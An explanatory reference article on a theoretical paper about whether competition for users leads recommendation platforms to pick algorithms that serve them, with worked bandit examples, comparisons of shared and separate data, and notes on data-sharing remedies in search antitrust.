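# Meena Jagadeesan on whether competition aligns digital platforms with their users

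## What does the paper ask, and how does it model competing platforms?

Meena Jagadeesan is a computer scientist who works where machine learning meets economics. The University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page lists her as an assistant professor of computer and information science. On her website, she describes a particular interest in the "competitive pressures" that arise in machine learning ecosystems, meaning settings where several parties with different interests depend on the same learning systems. Earlier, at UC Berkeley, she studied one of these pressures with Michael I. Jordan and Nika Haghtalab. In *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), they ask whether competition for users makes platforms choose the recommendation algorithms that serve those users best. The paper was published in June 2023 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large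 annual meeting on artificial intelligence.

"Alignment" is used here in an economic sense, to mean the degree to which market outcomes serve users. The paper is theoretical, with definitions and proofs but no experiments or market data. In its model, competition does not necessarily produce full alignment, whether the platforms keep their data to themselves or pool it.

### Price competition and why data may change it

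In standard economics, competition serves buyers of ordinary products very well. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, two firms sell an identical product. Each can supply the whole market at the same cost per unit, and buyers see both prices and choose the cheaper seller. An economics textbook from Macmillan gives the example of two stores selling the same games console, with a marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) of $150. If one store charges $200, the other can take all its customers by charging $199, the first can respond with $198, and so on until the price reaches $150. Below that, a store would lose money on every console. Two sellers are therefore enough to produce the same price as perfect competition among many sellers.

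The argument relies on the assumption that a buyer's benefit at a store depends only on what that store offers, not on how many other people shop there. A store with a worse offer therefore has no other way to keep its customers. On their conference poster, Jagadeesan and colleagues say that, in the conventional view, users "vote with their feet", which forces a firm to cater to them fully.

A search engine or a music service learns what to recommend from the people who use it, so the quality one user gets depends on both the platform's algorithm and how many others have supplied data. A platform with many users may therefore give better service than a rival with a better algorithm but few users. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that policy reports had already raised this concern, including a 2019 report by the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms, which suggested that accumulated data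 can lead to markets with a single dominant firm. In their view, there was still no formal model for examining the concern and its proposed remedies.

Economists had often modelled the advantages of size as a network effect, assuming that people benefit from others' participation. In this model, the advantage results from the platforms' learning.

### Bandits and exploration

The paper models each platform's task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits." A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to decide which to play. Here the arms are items a platform could recommend. A bandit algorithm is a rule for repeatedly choosing an arm based on the rewards from earlier choices.

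Each arm has an average reward that neither the platforms nor the users know at the start, but they have a prior, a probability distribution over what that average might be. When a user receives a recommendation, the reward is the arm's average plus random noise. The platform observes this reward and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the current beliefs the information state and treat an algorithm as a function from that state to a probability for each arm.

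Their illustration has two arms. The safe arm has a known average reward s. The risky arm's average reward is either high (h) or low (l), with s in between, so the information state is a single number p, the current probability that the risky arm's average is h. A greedy algorithm recommends the arm with the higher expected reward now, so it recommends the risky arm only when ph + (1 − p)l is at least s. Thompson sampling, a common alternative, recommends the risky arm with probability p.

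Suppose h is 1, l is 0, s is 0.4 and p is 0.3. The risky arm is worth 0.3 on average, so the greedy algorithm recommends the safe arm. Since the safe arm's average is already known, the platform learns nothing from the result and recommends it forever, even if the risky arm is better. Thompson sampling would try the risky arm 30% of the time. Recommending an option in order to learn about it is called exploration. Here, the user who is given the risky arm receives 0.1 less on average than the safe arm would provide, but the resulting knowledge is useful to everyone whose platform has the data.

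### The order of play

The market has two platforms and N users. Each arm has the same average reward for every user on both platforms. Users therefore have no personal tastes, so one user's experience is fully informative about what another would get.

1. Each platform commits to an algorithm from a given class. Call the choices A₁ and A₂.
2. All users, knowing these choices, simultaneously pick a platform and stay on it for the whole period.
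3. In each round every user receives a recommendation and a reward. The platforms then update their information states, and both may also receive some background information from outside the market.

Platforms in this game don't set prices, and a better algorithm costs them no more to run than a worse one. If users end up with a poor algorithm, cost cannot be the reason.

A user's utility is the expected sum of rewards over the T rounds, with later rounds discounted:

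U = E[ Σ βᵗ × (average reward of the arm recommended in round t) ]

With β = 1, all rounds count equally. The closer β is to zero, the more the first round counts relative to later ones, and a fully myopic user cares only about the current recommendation. Guy Aridor and colleagues studied competing bandit platforms with fully myopic users in 2020. Jagadeesan and colleagues allow for users who care about the future and for many users arriving in every round, so that one user's data can improve another user's later recommendations.

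The model uses Nash equilibrium to predict what users and platforms choose. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. The model applies this idea first to the users, taking A₁ and A₂ as given, and then to the platforms, which anticipate how users will respond.

The same pair of algorithms can have several user equilibria. Suppose both platforms run the same algorithm, each keeps its own data, and the algorithm does better with more data. If everyone is on platform 1, a user who switched to platform 2 would be worse off, because the algorithm there would have only that user's data to learn from. Everyone being on platform 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning, so is everyone being on platform 2.

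This creates a difficulty in saying what a platform wants. The authors take its objective to be its number of users, as a stand-in for revenue from advertising or subscriptions, but the number depends on which equilibrium the users reach. They resolve the matter pessimistically and count the users a platform would have at its worst user equilibrium:

v₁(A₁; A₂) = the minimum, over all user equilibria, of the number of users on platform 1

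and likewise for platform 2. In the case just described both platforms score zero, since for each of them there is an equilibrium in which the rival has everybody. The authors compare this with the zero profits of Bertrand's firms, with the caveat that once users have actually chosen, one platform may hold all N of them. A platform can raise its score above zero only with an algorithm that rules out every equilibrium in which the rival has all the users. Counting at the best equilibrium instead would have made the model useless: any pair of identical algorithms, however bad, would give each platform the maximum score of N and so count as an equilibrium.

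The model assumes that users cannot switch platforms midway, a strong assumption that the authors discuss in an appendix. They argue informally that allowing switching would not change the equilibria when platforms share data, provided that the class of algorithms includes mixtures of its members. When platforms have separate data, it is unclear what a switching user should be assumed to know, and the authors leave that case to future work.

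### Separate and shared data

The model can use either of two rules about data. With separate data, which Jagadeesan and colleagues describe as the status quo, each platform has its own information state and learns only from its own users. With shared data, rewards from both platforms' users update a single information state. Policy reports have proposed such sharing as a remedy for dominance. It also has some precedent in web search, where, as Jagadeesan and colleagues note, one system can query another and in effect build up common information.

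The rule determines what changes when a user switches platforms. The user always gets a new algorithm, but gets a new pool of data only if the platforms keep their data separate.

### Measuring alignment

The central quantity in the paper is R_A(n), the expected total reward of one user when n users, including that user, all use algorithm A and contribute to one pool of data. R_A(1) is a user's expected reward when alone on a platform, and R_A(N) is each user's expected reward when the whole population is there. R_A(n) doesn't always rise with n, because not every algorithm makes good use of extra data. For most of their results on separate data, the authors therefore assume that, for each algorithm, R_A(n) either strictly increases with n or stays constant. They prove that this assumption holds in some versions of the risky-safe problem.

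Two benchmarks follow from it. The single-user optimum, max R_A(1), is the best that any algorithm in the class can do for a user who is alone on a platform. The global optimum, max R_A(N), is the best that any algorithm in the class can do for each user when all N users generate data for one platform. Different algorithms may achieve the two optima.

Against these benchmarks the authors set the user quality level, which is their measure of alignment:

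Q(A₁, A₂) = min U(pᵢ; p₋ᵢ, A₁, A₂), over all user equilibria p and all users i

Here pᵢ is the platform that user i picks, and p₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's picks. Q is the lowest utility that any user gets in any user equilibrium, given the two platforms' algorithms. The alignment results would still hold if Q used any other user and any other of these equilibria instead of the worst case. The restriction to pure equilibria, in which each user definitely picks one platform, matters more. If users could randomize, they might scatter across the two platforms and split the data, and Q could then be much lower.

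In the paper, alignment is idealized when Q equals the best achievable utility and weak when Q is at least the single-user optimum. Under weak alignment, a user is no worse off than they would be alone, but may gain little or nothing from other people's data. In a market with only one user, the two benchmarks are equal and Bertrand's logic applies fully. A platform that offers the user less than max R_A(1) will lose them to a rival that offers it, so the user gets exactly that amount at any platform equilibrium. Any misalignment in the model must therefore come from users' effects on one another through data.

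Jagadeesan and colleagues discuss how far users fall short of the global optimum, but they never use "alignment gap" as a defined term. The label is this reference's own, and it means:

alignment gap = max R_A(N) − Q(A₁, A₂)

A gap of zero is idealized alignment.

### A small example

The following example is also this reference's own simplification and isn't from the paper. It uses the same two arms as before, with 10 users and two rounds that count equally. With probability 0.3, the risky arm always gives a reward of 1; otherwise, it always gives 0. The safe arm gives 0.4. Because there is no noise, if anyone tries the risky arm in round one, everyone in that data pool learns its reward before round two.

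An algorithm here is a number e between 0 and 1. In round one, the platform sends each user independently to the risky arm with probability e. In round two, it recommends whichever arm looks better given what it knows. Using a different rule in each round keeps the arithmetic short but departs from the paper, where algorithms may depend only on the information state, not on the round. If nobody tried the risky arm in round one, an algorithm of the paper's kind would have to keep exploring at the same rate in round two.

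In round one a user expects 0.3e + 0.4(1 − e), which is 0.4 − 0.1e. What happens in round two depends on whether anyone in the pool tried the risky arm. If nobody did, the platform plays safe and the user gets 0.4. If somebody did, the user gets 1 in the 30% of cases where the risky arm is good and 0.4 in the rest, or 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 on average. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 0.18 to each user. With n users in the pool, the chance that at least one of them tried the risky arm is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Adding the two rounds gives

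R_e(n) = 0.8 − 0.1e + 0.18[1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]

| Exploration rate e | Alone, R_e(1) | All ten together, R_e(10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.808 | 0.907 |
| 0.275 | 0.822 | 0.945 |
| 0.5 | 0.840 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

For a single user, the formula reduces to 0.8 + 0.08e. By trying the risky arm, the user loses 0.1 now but gains 0.18 in the next round. The user should therefore try it with certainty (e = 1), which gives the single-user optimum of 0.88.

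With ten users, sending everybody to the risky arm is wasteful, since they could all learn the same thing from one try. Setting the derivative of R_e(10) to zero gives 1.8(1 − e)⁹ = 0.1, so e is about 0.275 and the global optimum is about 0.945. On average, between two and three users explore, with a 4% chance that nobody does. A platform that could pick exactly one explorer at random would do better, at 0.97 per user, but the model draws each user's recommendation independently.

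The example also shows roughly what users would lose by splitting up between the platforms. If both platforms explore at a rate of 0.275 and keep their data separate, each user's expected total is 0.945 when all ten are on the same platform. It falls to about 0.918 when each user tosses a coin to choose a platform, because the users on one platform no longer learn from those on the other.

The two benchmarks thus differ by 0.065. If competition left users with 0.88 each, the alignment gap would equal this difference, or about 7% of what they could have had.

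## What happens when each platform keeps its own data?

When platforms keep their data separate, competition guarantees users only the single-user optimum, though outcomes can be as good as the global optimum. The reasoning starts from a market with one user, who loses nobody else's data by leaving a platform. When there are many users, someone who leaves a large platform on their own loses the data everyone else supplies, so the platform can keep its users with an algorithm well short of the best.

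### One user

In Theorem 1, Jagadeesan and colleagues show that competing for a single user leads platforms to idealized alignment, by the same logic as Bertrand competition. This holds for any class of algorithms, whether the platforms share their data or keep it separate.

If neither platform runs the best algorithm for a lone user, the one offering the user less (or either, if they tie) has a worst-case score of zero and could raise it to one by switching to the best algorithm. But only one platform needs to run the best algorithm. If platform 1 does, no algorithm guarantees platform 2 the user, so platform 2 loses nothing by running a bad one.

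In the two-round example, a platform with an exploration rate of e = 0.5 offers a lone user 0.84 and loses that user to a rival with e = 1, which offers 0.88.

### Why everyone gathers on one platform

With more users, the argument relies on the assumption that R_A(n) either rises with every additional user or never changes. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the first kind of algorithm strictly information monotonic and the second information constant. An algorithm that always recommended the arm that looked worse could violate this assumption, since more data might make its recommendations worse.

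The assumption is proved for more algorithms when users value future rewards as much as immediate ones. For undiscounted rewards in continuous time, Jagadeesan and her coauthors prove strict monotonicity for nearly every algorithm in the risky-safe problem, requiring only that it settle on the right arm as the evidence becomes conclusive. For discounted rewards, their proof covers Thompson sampling and its mixtures with random exploration, but only with two users and a finite number of rounds. In the ten-user example, the assumption holds at every exploration rate e. R_e(n) rises with n when e is between 0 and 1. It is constant at e = 0, where nobody learns anything, and at e = 1, where each user's own trial already reveals the truth.

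Under this assumption, users cannot settle into a split between the platforms if at least one of the two algorithms is strictly monotonic. This is Lemma 12 in the paper, and its proof is short. Suppose n₁ users are on platform 1, n₂ are on platform 2, both numbers are positive, and A₁ is strictly monotonic. If nobody wants to move, two conditions must hold:

R_A₁(n₁) ≥ R_A₂(n₂ + 1), or someone on platform 1 would leave

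R_A₂(n₂) ≥ R_A₁(n₁ + 1), or someone on platform 2 would leave

Since A₁ improves with data, R_A₁(n₁ + 1) is greater than R_A₁(n₁). Combining the three inequalities gives R_A₂(n₂) > R_A₂(n₂ + 1), which contradicts the assumption because platform 2 would get worse when it gained a user. For example, if both platforms explore at a rate of 0.275 and have five users each, every user gets about 0.916. A user who switched would be one of six on the other platform and get about 0.926.

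That leaves two candidates for a user equilibrium: everyone on platform 1 or everyone on platform 2. Everyone stays on platform 1 if and only if

R_A₁(N) ≥ R_A₂(1)

The left side is what a user gets with the whole population's data, and the right side is what the same user would get as platform 2's only customer. Platform 1 can therefore keep everybody even if A₂ is the better algorithm for every number of users.

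### Every level between the two benchmarks

Theorem 2 needs one more condition, utility richness, which ensures that platforms can choose among algorithms of many different qualities. The values of R_A(N) across the class must form an unbroken interval, some algorithm must attain the highest value, and at least one must give R_A(N) no higher than the single-user optimum. The condition is mild, because an ordinary class of algorithms can usually meet it once we add versions that pick an arm at random some fraction of the time. In the example, R_e(10) takes every value from 0.80 to about 0.945.

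Theorem 2 shows that every quality level from the single-user optimum to the global optimum then occurs at some platform equilibrium. For any level α in that range, suppose both platforms run an algorithm A with R_A(N) = α, and platform 1 then switches to another algorithm. If all users are on platform 2, a user who moves to platform 1 alone gets at most the single-user optimum, which is no more than α. Having all users on platform 2 is therefore still a user equilibrium, and platform 1's worst-case score is still zero. The same holds for platform 2, so neither platform gains by switching. All users end up on the same platform, and each gets α.

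Theorem 3 limits how well or badly users can do at any platform equilibrium, including those where the platforms run different algorithms. No user can do better than with everyone's data and the best algorithm for that case. Users also always get at least the single-user optimum, which is weak alignment. If everyone were on platform 2 and got less than that, platform 1 would score zero, but it could switch to the algorithm that is best for a lone user. Someone would then leave platform 2, raising platform 1's score above zero, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium.

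For two identical platforms in the example, the condition R_e(10) ≥ 0.88 simplifies to (1 − e)⁹ ≤ 5/9, which holds for every exploration rate e from about 0.063 to 1. At the lowest of these rates, a platform has a 6.3% chance of sending each user to the risky arm in round one, and a 52% chance of sending none of the ten. Each user gets 0.88 instead of the possible 0.945, and nobody leaves. A rival that explored at the ideal rate of 0.275 would give all ten users 0.945 if they moved together, but the first to move would expect only 0.822.

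Exploring too much can be just as bad for users as exploring too little, since they also get 0.88 at e = 1. They get about 0.930 at both e = 0.15 and e = 0.5. A platform with e below 0.063 can lose its users to a rival. At e = 0.05, for example, it gives its ten users about 0.867 each, and a rival with e = 1 can take all of them.

### What sets the size of the gap

The alignment gap can be as large as the difference between the two benchmarks, which depends partly on the number of users. Changing only that number in the example gives:

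| Users N | Lowest exploration rate that keeps everyone | Global optimum | Largest alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 0.894 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.945 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.974 | 0.094 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.979 | 0.099 |

The gap approaches 0.1, the amount one user loses by trying the risky arm. A lone user bears that whole loss, while a large population can spread the loss from a few trials across so many users that it is negligible. A bigger platform can also keep its users with a lower exploration rate, because the chance that at least one of them explores grows with their number.

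For a longer learning period, Jagadeesan and colleagues estimate the gap from an algorithm's regret, which is how much less it earns in total than it would by always choosing the best arm. Their formulas contain an error, because they imply that more data would make each user worse off. The full version of the paper gives a regret of √T for one user over T rounds and √(NT) when N users share a platform. With T = 10,000 and N = 100, regret would rise from 100 to 1,000 as the other 99 users joined. The AAAI version has the same formulas.

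√(NT) is probably the combined regret of all N users, who together supply NT observations. Dividing by N gives √(T/N) per user, which is 10 in this case, against 100 for a user alone (both up to constants). A standard result gives the same answer. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) note in *Competing Bandits* that good algorithms such as Thompson sampling have regret of order 1/√n per recommendation after n observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. By round t, a platform with N users has roughly Nt observations, and adding up 1/√(Nt) over T rounds gives about 2√(T/N). The printed formulas also subtract this total from the best arm's expected reward in a single round, when they should subtract it from T times that reward.

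None of the theorems relies on this passage, and the corrected version supports the authors' point that the gap can be substantial. But a difference of 90 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.009 per round, and this average shrinks as T grows. If the arms never change, most of the loss comes early, while there is still much to learn.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest informally that the range of outcomes is narrower when users discount the future somewhat than when they don't discount it at all, but the range can widen as a share of the global optimum. In the ten-user example, the largest gap is about 7% of the global optimum when the rounds count equally, but about 10% when round two counts 0.56 times as much as round one. At that point exploring is no longer worthwhile for a lone user, though it still is for a group of ten. It stops being worthwhile for the group only when round two counts less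 than about 0.06 times as much as round one, and the gap then falls to zero.

### Myopic users and greedy platforms

Fully myopic users care only about the first recommendation, which a platform makes before it has any data from them. R_A(1) therefore equals R_A(N) for every algorithm, so there is no gap between the two benchmarks. In the example, only the first-round reward of 0.4 − 0.1e matters to these users, and competition pushes e to zero.

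Aridor and colleagues reach a similar result but present it as a failure of competition. In their theoretical model, users arrive one at a time, and each goes to the platform with the higher expected reward for that visit. Each platform learns only from its own visitors. If ties are broken evenly, both platforms choose the greedy algorithm in the only equilibrium, because a platform that explores against a greedy rival must at some point offer a lower expected reward. The next user then goes to the rival, and so does every user after that, since the exploring platform gets no new data to catch up with. When both platforms are greedy, both learn poorly, and users as a whole do badly.

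Jagadeesan and colleagues see no conflict here, since each myopic user gets what is best for them at the time. The disagreement is about how to measure users' outcomes. Over both rounds of the example, a greedy platform gives each user 0.80, less than the 0.88 that patient users are guaranteed. Myopic users' outcomes count as fully aligned only because these users place no value on what exploration would have brought them later.

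Weaker competition can help in the model of Aridor and colleagues. If a small share of users pick a platform at random, a platform that explores always gets some data, and a sufficiently better algorithm eventually wins nearly all the other users. Even then, a platform can beat any non-greedy algorithm by running the same algorithm with some greedy choices mixed in.

### Early entry

Many outcomes are possible with patient users, so it matters how a market reaches one of them. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider a market in which one platform enters first and starts with all the users. The newcomer has no data, so it can attract a user only if R_A₂(1) is greater than R_A₁(N). The incumbent therefore keeps its users as long as it provides the single-user optimum, the worst level in the range.

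The incumbent is even safer if it has used a head start to learn. Suppose that in the example it already knows whether the risky arm is good. It could then give each user 0.58 per round, or 1.16 in total, while a newcomer can offer a lone user at most 0.88. The incumbent could therefore give each user up to 0.28 less in total without losing anyone.

The model does not predict that the incumbent will offer users less than it could. A platform's score depends only on its number of users, and the incumbent keeps them all wherever its offer falls in the range. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that other motives determine how much it offers. Concern for its reputation could lead a platform to offer more, while income from advertisements that users would rather not see could lead it to offer less.

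Jagadeesan and her coauthors describe their theorems as a formal account of the concern about dominant firms in the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms' *Final Report* (2019). The committee, a group of academics and policy experts assembled at the University of Chicago, called the process that leads to such dominance "tipping". Data contributes to tipping because more users bring more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. A newcomer with few users has little data to improve its service, which makes it harder to attract more.

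The model reproduces the last part of this account, in which an incumbent with everyone's data is hard to dislodge, but under weaker conditions than the committee had in mind. The committee suggested that returns to data may increase, since knowing both a person's income and how far they live from a hotel can be worth much more to an advertiser than knowing either fact alone. Lemma 12 requires only that one more user's data help a little. In the example, returns to data diminish and users still gather on one platform, partly because nothing else distinguishes the platforms for them, so even a tiny advantage decides their choice.

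The model omits much of the committee's account, however. The committee also blamed economies of scale, the benefits of being on the same network as one's friends, people's tendency to stick with default settings, and incumbents' efforts to keep rivals out. It described an early phase in which firms compete fiercely to become the winner, and gave the example of Uber and Lyft subsidizing rides. The model has no such phase because the platforms choose only once. The committee also noted that a newcomer may be a large platform from another market, with its own users and data. The inequality above would then understate what the newcomer can offer.

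Aridor and colleagues find that giving one platform a head start can be good for users. In their simulations, platforms choose between a greedy algorithm, a mostly greedy one that picks at random 5% of the time, and Thompson sampling. Each of 2,000 users goes to the platform with the higher average over its last 100 rewards. If one platform operates alone for long enough at the start, Thompson sampling is its best choice whatever the newcomer does, and users do better overall than when both platforms start together. While it is alone, the incumbent can explore without driving anyone away, and it needs to perform well by the time the rival arrives. The newcomer still faces a barrier to entry. In one setting with a head start of 200 rounds, its best choice against Thompson sampling won it only about 12% of the users.

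In both papers, an early start is hard to overcome, but its effect on quality differs. The incumbent in the simulations has to win each new user, so it keeps benefiting from a better service. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, users choose once for the whole period, and the incumbent gains nothing by offering them more than the single-user optimum.

### Expectations, random choices and switching

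Even the guarantee of the single-user optimum depends on platforms judging their algorithms by the worst user equilibrium. If they used the best one instead, any pair of identical algorithms would be stable, including two that never explore and give users only 0.80. If platforms instead expected users to move together to whichever platform could serve them all best, each would try to offer more than the other, as with a single user, and competition would lead to the global optimum of 0.945. The range in Theorem 2 thus comes from a coordination problem, because users would gain by moving together but no platform can count on them to do so.

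The guarantee can also fail if users choose at random. When both platforms run the same algorithm, every user tossing a coin is an equilibrium, because the platforms are then equally attractive. At e = 0.063, dividing the data this way leaves each user in the example with about 0.847 on average, below the floor of 0.88. Neither platform has a reason to change, since it would still score zero in the equilibrium where everyone chooses the other. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out this possibility in an appendix, but their formula is slightly off. It counts the users on a person's platform as the number of heads in N coin tosses, but that person is certainly there, so the correct count is one plus the number of heads in N − 1 tosses. The even split is also fragile, because if users leaned even slightly toward one platform, everyone's best response would be to join it.

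The authors leave open what happens with separate data when users can switch platforms partway through, which could matter a great deal. Suppose nine users in the example are on a platform that explores at the ideal rate of 0.275, and the tenth spends round one on a rival that never explores. That user gets the safe 0.4, then joins the others in round two and benefits from what they learned, for an expected total of 0.97 instead of 0.945. If all ten did the same, the first platform would have no users to learn from in round one.

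## Does sharing data between platforms close the gap?

Sharing data removes the lock-in that protects a poor algorithm when platforms keep their data separate. But in the cases that Jagadeesan and colleagues work out, users still fall short of the global optimum because they free-ride. Each user benefits when others explore but would rather not do the exploring, and competition makes platforms cater to that preference.

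### Why sharing looks like a cure

With shared data, a user who changes platforms gets a new algorithm but keeps the benefit of everyone's data. Suppose all the users in the ten-user example are on a platform that explores too much, at e = 0.5, and each gets 0.930. A rival explores at the ideal rate of 0.275. The first user to move would get only 0.822 with separate data, but 0.952 with shared data, because that user would still learn from the other nine. The others have the same reason to move, and once all ten are with the rival, each gets the global optimum of 0.945.

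When platforms share data, a large user base no longer makes up for a worse algorithm, so they can compete only on their algorithms, much as firms in Bertrand's model compete only on price.

### Why exploration falls too far

The same pressure continues past the ideal rate. If nine users explore at 0.275, the tenth would get 0.970 from a platform that never explored, since the others will probably find out about the risky arm anyway. In general, if nine users explore at rate e and the tenth at rate x, the tenth user's utility is

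0.8 − 0.1x + 0.18[1 − (1 − x)(1 − e)⁹]

Exploring loses this user 0.1 and gains them 0.18 only if none of the other nine users tries the risky arm. If each of the nine tries it with probability e, the chance that none does is (1 − e)⁹. The user is indifferent when (1 − e)⁹ = 0.1/0.18, so e is about 0.063. The user prefers a platform that explores less if the others explore more than that, and one that explores more if they explore less.

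Competition therefore drives both platforms to an exploration rate of 0.063. If both explore at a higher rate, or both at a lower one, either can take all ten users by choosing a rate slightly closer to 0.063 than its rival's. No other pair of rates, equal or unequal, is an equilibrium in this example.

At 0.063 each user gets 0.88, which is the single-user optimum and the worst outcome in the separate-data range. Adding users does not raise what each one gets. With 1,000 users the global optimum rises to 0.979, but each user's exploration rate falls so far that everyone still gets 0.88.

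### Lemma 6 and the users' game

Lemma 6 extends this reasoning to any class of algorithms by comparing the market with a simpler game, G, that has no platforms. In G, each of N players picks an algorithm, the algorithms all learn from one pool of data, and each player receives the rewards from their own algorithm's choices. By the lemma, it is an equilibrium for both platforms to run algorithm A if and only if it is an equilibrium of G for every player to choose A.

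When both platforms run A and share data, every user gets R_A(N) on either platform. Any division of the users is then a user equilibrium, including those that leave one platform empty, so both platforms have a worst-case score of zero. If platform 1 switches to another algorithm, B, its score stays at zero as long as having every user on platform 2 is still a user equilibrium, meaning that no single user would gain by using B while the rest use A. This is also the condition for A to be an equilibrium of G. If some user would gain, platform 1's score rises above zero, so the original pair of algorithms was not an equilibrium.

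So platforms do give users what they want, which is the best algorithm for one person, taking everyone else's exploration as given. The best algorithm for the group generally explores more.

### Strategic experimentation

Economists had already studied a game very close to G. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the two-armed bandit from one player to many who can learn from each other's trials. Information is then a public good, and players are tempted to let others produce it. But Bolton and Harris also found that a player may explore more now because the result could lead others to explore sooner, and the player will learn from what they find.

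In the game's continuous-time version, each player divides every moment between the safe arm and the risky arm according to the current belief q, the probability that the risky arm is good. Jagadeesan and colleagues restate a formula from Bolton and Harris's later work on players who do not discount the future. Starting from belief p, player 1's utility is

K = ∫ G(p, q) × [r₁(q) − F(q)] / [b + f₁(q) + … + f_N(q)] dq

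Here fᵢ(q) is the share of time that player i spends on the risky arm at belief q, and r₁(q) is player 1's expected reward at that belief. F(q) is the reward the player would expect after learning the truth, so the numerator is a loss. In the denominator, b is background information, measured in full-time explorers. G(p, q) is a positive weight, unrelated to the game G.

The loss at each belief is therefore the current shortfall from not knowing, divided by the speed of learning. A player's own exploration affects both the shortfall and the speed, but other people's exploration affects only the speed, so the player benefits from it without giving anything up.

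The thresholds for exploring follow from maximizing the formula at each belief, though the paper does not state them. Let V = q(h − s) be the value of knowing the truth, and let C = s − qh − (1 − q)l be the cost of exploring when the risky arm looks worse. A lone player explores full time if V/C is above b, and otherwise not at all. N cooperating players explore full time if V/C is above b/N. N players who each act in their own interest spend a share (V/C − b)/(N − 1) of their time exploring, limited to between 0 and 1.

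With the example's arms and q = 0.3, V is 0.18 and C is 0.1. If background information is worth one full-time explorer, the results are:

| Players | Time each spends exploring | Loss at this belief, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | 100% | 0.14 |
| Ten, each choosing for themselves | 8.9% | 0.10 |
| Ten, cooperating | 100% | 0.025 |

Together, the ten self-interested players explore less than one person would alone. They are still better off than that person because they divide the exploration among themselves and all use the results.

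### What the theorems establish

Theorems 4, 5 and 7 all concern symmetric equilibria, in which both platforms run the same algorithm.

Theorem 4 covers users who do not discount the future, with some background information arriving from outside the market. For any prior p strictly between 0 and 1 and any finite, positive level of noise in the background information, there is a risky-safe problem in which every symmetric equilibrium has the same user quality level, α*, and

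max R_A(1) < α* < max R_A(N)

The class of algorithms includes every randomized rule that plays the safe arm when the risky one is certainly bad, plays the risky arm when it is certainly good, and is continuous at those two extremes. Cooperating users would reach the global optimum by switching from the safe arm to the risky one at a single belief, but the equilibrium algorithm cannot reach it because it moves between the arms gradually.

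Theorem 5 covers users who do discount the future, with no background information. For any discount rate β above zero and any prior strictly between 0 and 1, it states that there is a risky-safe problem with a single symmetric quality level α*, where

max R_A(1) ≤ α* < max R_A(N)

In continuous time, a reward at time t has weight e^(−βt), so a higher β means less patient users. The upper inequality is strict, as in Theorem 4, but the lower one is not, so users may get no more than the single-user optimum. The construction starts with a risky arm that looks better than the safe one. If the results disappoint, users explore less and less, and the belief approaches a lower limit without reaching it.

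Theorem 7 applies to any bandit problem, provided that every algorithm in the class is side information monotonic, meaning that adding other people's data never makes the algorithm's user worse off on average, whatever algorithms those people use. Under this assumption, the quality level at any symmetric equilibrium is at least the single-user optimum and at most the global optimum. The proof of the lower bound uses the game G, in which a player could always choose the best algorithm for a lone user, and other people's data would not make it worse. The equilibrium algorithm is a best response, so it must give at least as much.

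This argument also explains why users in the two-round example get only the floor, while users in Theorem 4 get more. In the example, one trial reveals the truth, so a user who is certain to explore gains nothing from other people's data. Rewards in Theorem 4 are noisy, so even a user who ignored everyone else when choosing an algorithm would learn faster with other people's data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the shared-data outcome on their poster as a unique equilibrium strictly between the benchmarks. That fits Theorem 4, but the rest of the paper doesn't fully support it. The proofs establish uniqueness only among symmetric equilibria in particular risky-safe problems, and Theorem 5 does not rule out an outcome at the lower benchmark.

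Jagadeesan and her coauthors argue informally that these results would still hold if users could switch platforms in every round. A user who sees the shared information and moves between two platforms is in effect running a mixture of their algorithms. If the class of algorithms already includes such mixtures, a player in G could choose them directly, so switching adds no new options. The class must be broad, because a user might choose one platform at some beliefs and the other at different beliefs, rather than mix the two in fixed proportions.

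### Is sharing worse than keeping data separate?

The separate-data results also apply in Theorem 4's setting, so Jagadeesan and colleagues can compare the two regimes directly. Sharing is strictly better for users than the worst separate-data equilibrium and strictly worse than the best one. They do not extend the comparison to Theorem 5 because the separate-data theorems require algorithms that improve with more data, and some of Theorem 5's algorithms may not.

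From this they conclude that sharing is worse for users than separate data combined with a mechanism that steers the market to its best equilibrium. The conclusion is correct but weak, because it compares the predicted outcome of sharing with the best equilibrium under separate data, which is the global optimum and which no policy in the model could beat. They do not design such a mechanism. The one selection process they discuss in any detail, early entry by one platform, can lead to the worst equilibrium, in which case sharing would be the better policy.

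A regulator able to steer platforms could do so whether or not they share data. In the example, requiring both platforms to explore at 0.275 would give every user 0.945 in either case. The regulator would need to know the right rate, which is hard to work out for a real recommendation system.

Sharing also has advantages that this comparison leaves out. When both platforms run the same algorithm on shared data, how users divide between them doesn't matter, so nothing is lost when users scatter. A newcomer also starts with everything the incumbent has learned. In the example, it could immediately match a fully informed incumbent's 1.16, which would eliminate the incumbent's 0.28 of slack.

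### Search data and the law

Policy reports proposed data sharing before there were theorems about it. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite several, including *Competition Policy for the Digital Era* (2019), which Jacques Crémer and two co-authors wrote for the European Commission. Web search is now the main test case for data sharing.

A U.S. federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's 2025 remedies require Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and user-interaction data. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

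Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymized data on queries, rankings, clicks and views, on fair terms. Google's first version of the dataset, launched in March 2024, left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months. This and a second privacy threshold removed 90–100% of distinct queries, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Only one company took a license, and it acquired only a small sample.

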